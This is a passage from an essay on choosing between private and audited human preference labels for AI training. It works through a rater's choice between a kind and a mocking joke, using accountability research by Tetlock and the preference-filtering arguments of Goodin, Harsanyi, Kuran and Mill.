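In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They randomly assigned some to answer anonymously. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Half of all the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating their positions, and the other half did so afterwards.

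The researchers scored the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant the person saw only one side, and 3 meant they recognised more than one side but didn't connect them. The researchers also scored positions from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more liberal answers.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position stated first | Position, thoughts written first |
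|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

People who didn't know the audience's views and hadn't yet committed to a position thought in the most complex way. People who knew the audience's views moved their own positions towards them. People who had already stated a position mostly looked for reasons why they were right, and they thought more simply than people who expected no audience.

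Tetlock and colleagues found that people shifted significantly toward another person's view only if they had written down their thoughts first, though the researchers had thought the shift might be automatic. Those people seem to have imagined the other person's point of view and partly adopted it. A rater who chooses A when an auditor is watching may likewise have reconsidered rather than lied.

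These results support Mill only under narrow conditions. Even the highest-scoring group averaged about 2 on a seven-point scale, and complex thinking isn't necessarily correct. Mill also believed that scrutiny was most valuable to people who disagreed with their audience. Among participants who expected to face a liberal, the more conservative ones thought in somewhat more complex ways than the liberals, but there was no such difference among those who expected to face a conservative.

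*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. He said the useful kind requires an audience that people respect and whose views they don't know, and no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

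Workplace research may be less encouraging still. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies evaluated material for an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over objectively accurate information. A review by Hall (2015) lists flawed performance evaluations among the harms that researchers have linked to accountability, which is a bad sign for people whose job is to evaluate AI outputs.

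Raters know the views of an auditor who enforces a written guideline, so they are likely to conform to them. Asking a rater to click first and explain afterwards invites self-justification, and when Wu swapped the replies, people easily defended even choices they had never made. It would be better to tell the rater, before she reads the jokes, that she may have to explain her choice to an unknown user, and to have her write down considerations on both sides before she clicks. This might help less with jokes than with the death penalty.

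### Preferences that should not count

A sincere and carefully considered preference can still be a bad reason to do something. *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 1995) begins with a problem for utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy people's interests or preferences as far as possible. If every satisfaction counts, a sadist's pleasure counts in the same way as a starving person's meal. The usual remedy is to give people rights, which rule out some decisions whatever the majority wants. Goodin would instead exclude certain preferences before adding up the rest.

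A developer could likewise train on every label and then forbid the model to mock people who stammer, or it could leave out the labels that reward mockery. Goodin points out that the two aren't equivalent, because a bad preference can still influence the choice among permitted options. A model trained on all the labels might obey the ban and still pick the most hurtful joke allowed.

Goodin justifies filtering people's preferences mostly by their own wishes. A smoker who keeps failing to quit has a preference about their own preferences, and their wish to stop may be a better guide than their next cigarette. People may also agree to stop meddling in one another's lives if everybody else does the same. If the rater wishes she didn't find cruelty funny, her choice of A expresses the taste she would like to have, and calling it simply false would be misleading.

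Goodin also thinks people filter their own preferences when they decide things together. Observers of village meetings in Thailand found that people's votes on public works often differed from what they had said beforehand, and that community interests became more important during the discussion.

One of his explanations doesn't depend on an audience. A single vote almost never decides an election, so voters gain little by voting selfishly and may prefer the satisfaction of doing the right thing. Kuran starts from the same fact and concludes that people will consider their reputation and integrity. The two accounts are compatible, since people who can't affect the outcome may think of their reputation in public and their conscience in private.

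One label hardly affects a model either, so it may be possible to get public-spirited labels in private. The ultimatum games run by Treiman and colleagues are some evidence for this, because training an AI made people stricter about fairness without making their choices any more visible to the researchers.

The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, gave another reason to filter preferences. He distinguished personal preferences, which favour oneself and one's friends, from moral preferences, which give everyone equal weight. To find your moral preference between two rules, you imagine having an equal chance of being any of the n people affected. You should then choose the rule with the higher average utility:

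W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the calculation of average utility. He argued that we care about satisfying other people's preferences out of sympathy, and that sympathy can't oblige us to help one person hurt another. Suppose 100 people each gain 1 unit from laughing at the mocking joke, and the colleague loses 50. If all the gains count, the average effect is (100 − 50) / 101, or about +0.5, so telling the joke seems right. If all of the laughter is malicious, only the colleague's loss counts, and the average is −50 / 101, or about −0.5.

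This exclusion fits awkwardly with Harsanyi's own principle that what is good for a person depends ultimately on that person's wants. It is also hard to apply to a preference label, because a click on B doesn't show why anyone laughed. Some people may enjoy the colleague's humiliation, which Harsanyi would exclude, and others may enjoy clever wordplay, which he would count. If half of the 100 laugh at the wordplay, their 50 units balance the harm.

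Someone also has to do the filtering. Goodin wants officials who override preferences to answer to voters later, but AI developers don't face elections. A strict filter could also remove legitimate complaints. *Bleaching preferences* argues that public deliberation should include self-interested preferences, and the colleague's wish not to be mocked is one of them.

### One joke and three questions

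These arguments would lead a developer to treat the rater's two labels differently.

| Concern | What the developer would train on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure hides sincere preferences (Kuran) | B, the private choice | It shows what she enjoys, not what a chatbot should tell others |
| A choice that affects others is a trust (Mill) | A, if she chose it in view of the people affected | If her employer is watching, the private choice may be the smaller evil |
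| People can disown a preference (Goodin) | A, if she wishes she didn't enjoy B | Her click doesn't record that wish |
| Malice should not count (Harsanyi) | A, if B is funny only because it hurts | Her reason for laughing is unknown |
| Accountability can improve thinking (Tetlock) | A, if she considered both sides first and didn't know the auditor's view | An ordinary quality check meets neither condition |

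Kuran explains how a person's public and private choices come to differ, without recommending that anyone act on the private one. Which label to use depends on what the developer wants to know.

If a rater is asked whether they found B funny, the question has a factual answer, and the answer they give in private is more likely to be right. Mill and Harsanyi give no reason to prefer a polite falsehood here. A researcher who wants to know how many people enjoy cruel jokes needs the true number, even if it is unpleasant.

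Which joke she would like to hear herself is a matter of taste. She is in the position of Mill's club member, and a developer could reasonably use her private choice to personalise the jokes a chatbot tells only her. Harsanyi's objection to malice would still apply, but much less strongly if the joke never reaches anyone it could hurt. If she asks for jokes to send round the office, more than her taste matters.

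If the question is which joke the chatbot should tell anyone who asks, her answer helps set a rule for other people, including the colleague, so she should be able to give reasons she would be willing to defend to him. This favours A whether or not an auditor is present. An auditor who loved cruel jokes could have pushed her towards B.

A developer can learn more by also asking the question about the rule in private. If the rater still recommends A, the developer can use each of her answers for the purpose it suits. If she privately recommends B for everyone, her visible choice of A was probably preference falsification. A developer who still trains on A can't claim to be following her wishes and has to defend that decision on moral grounds.
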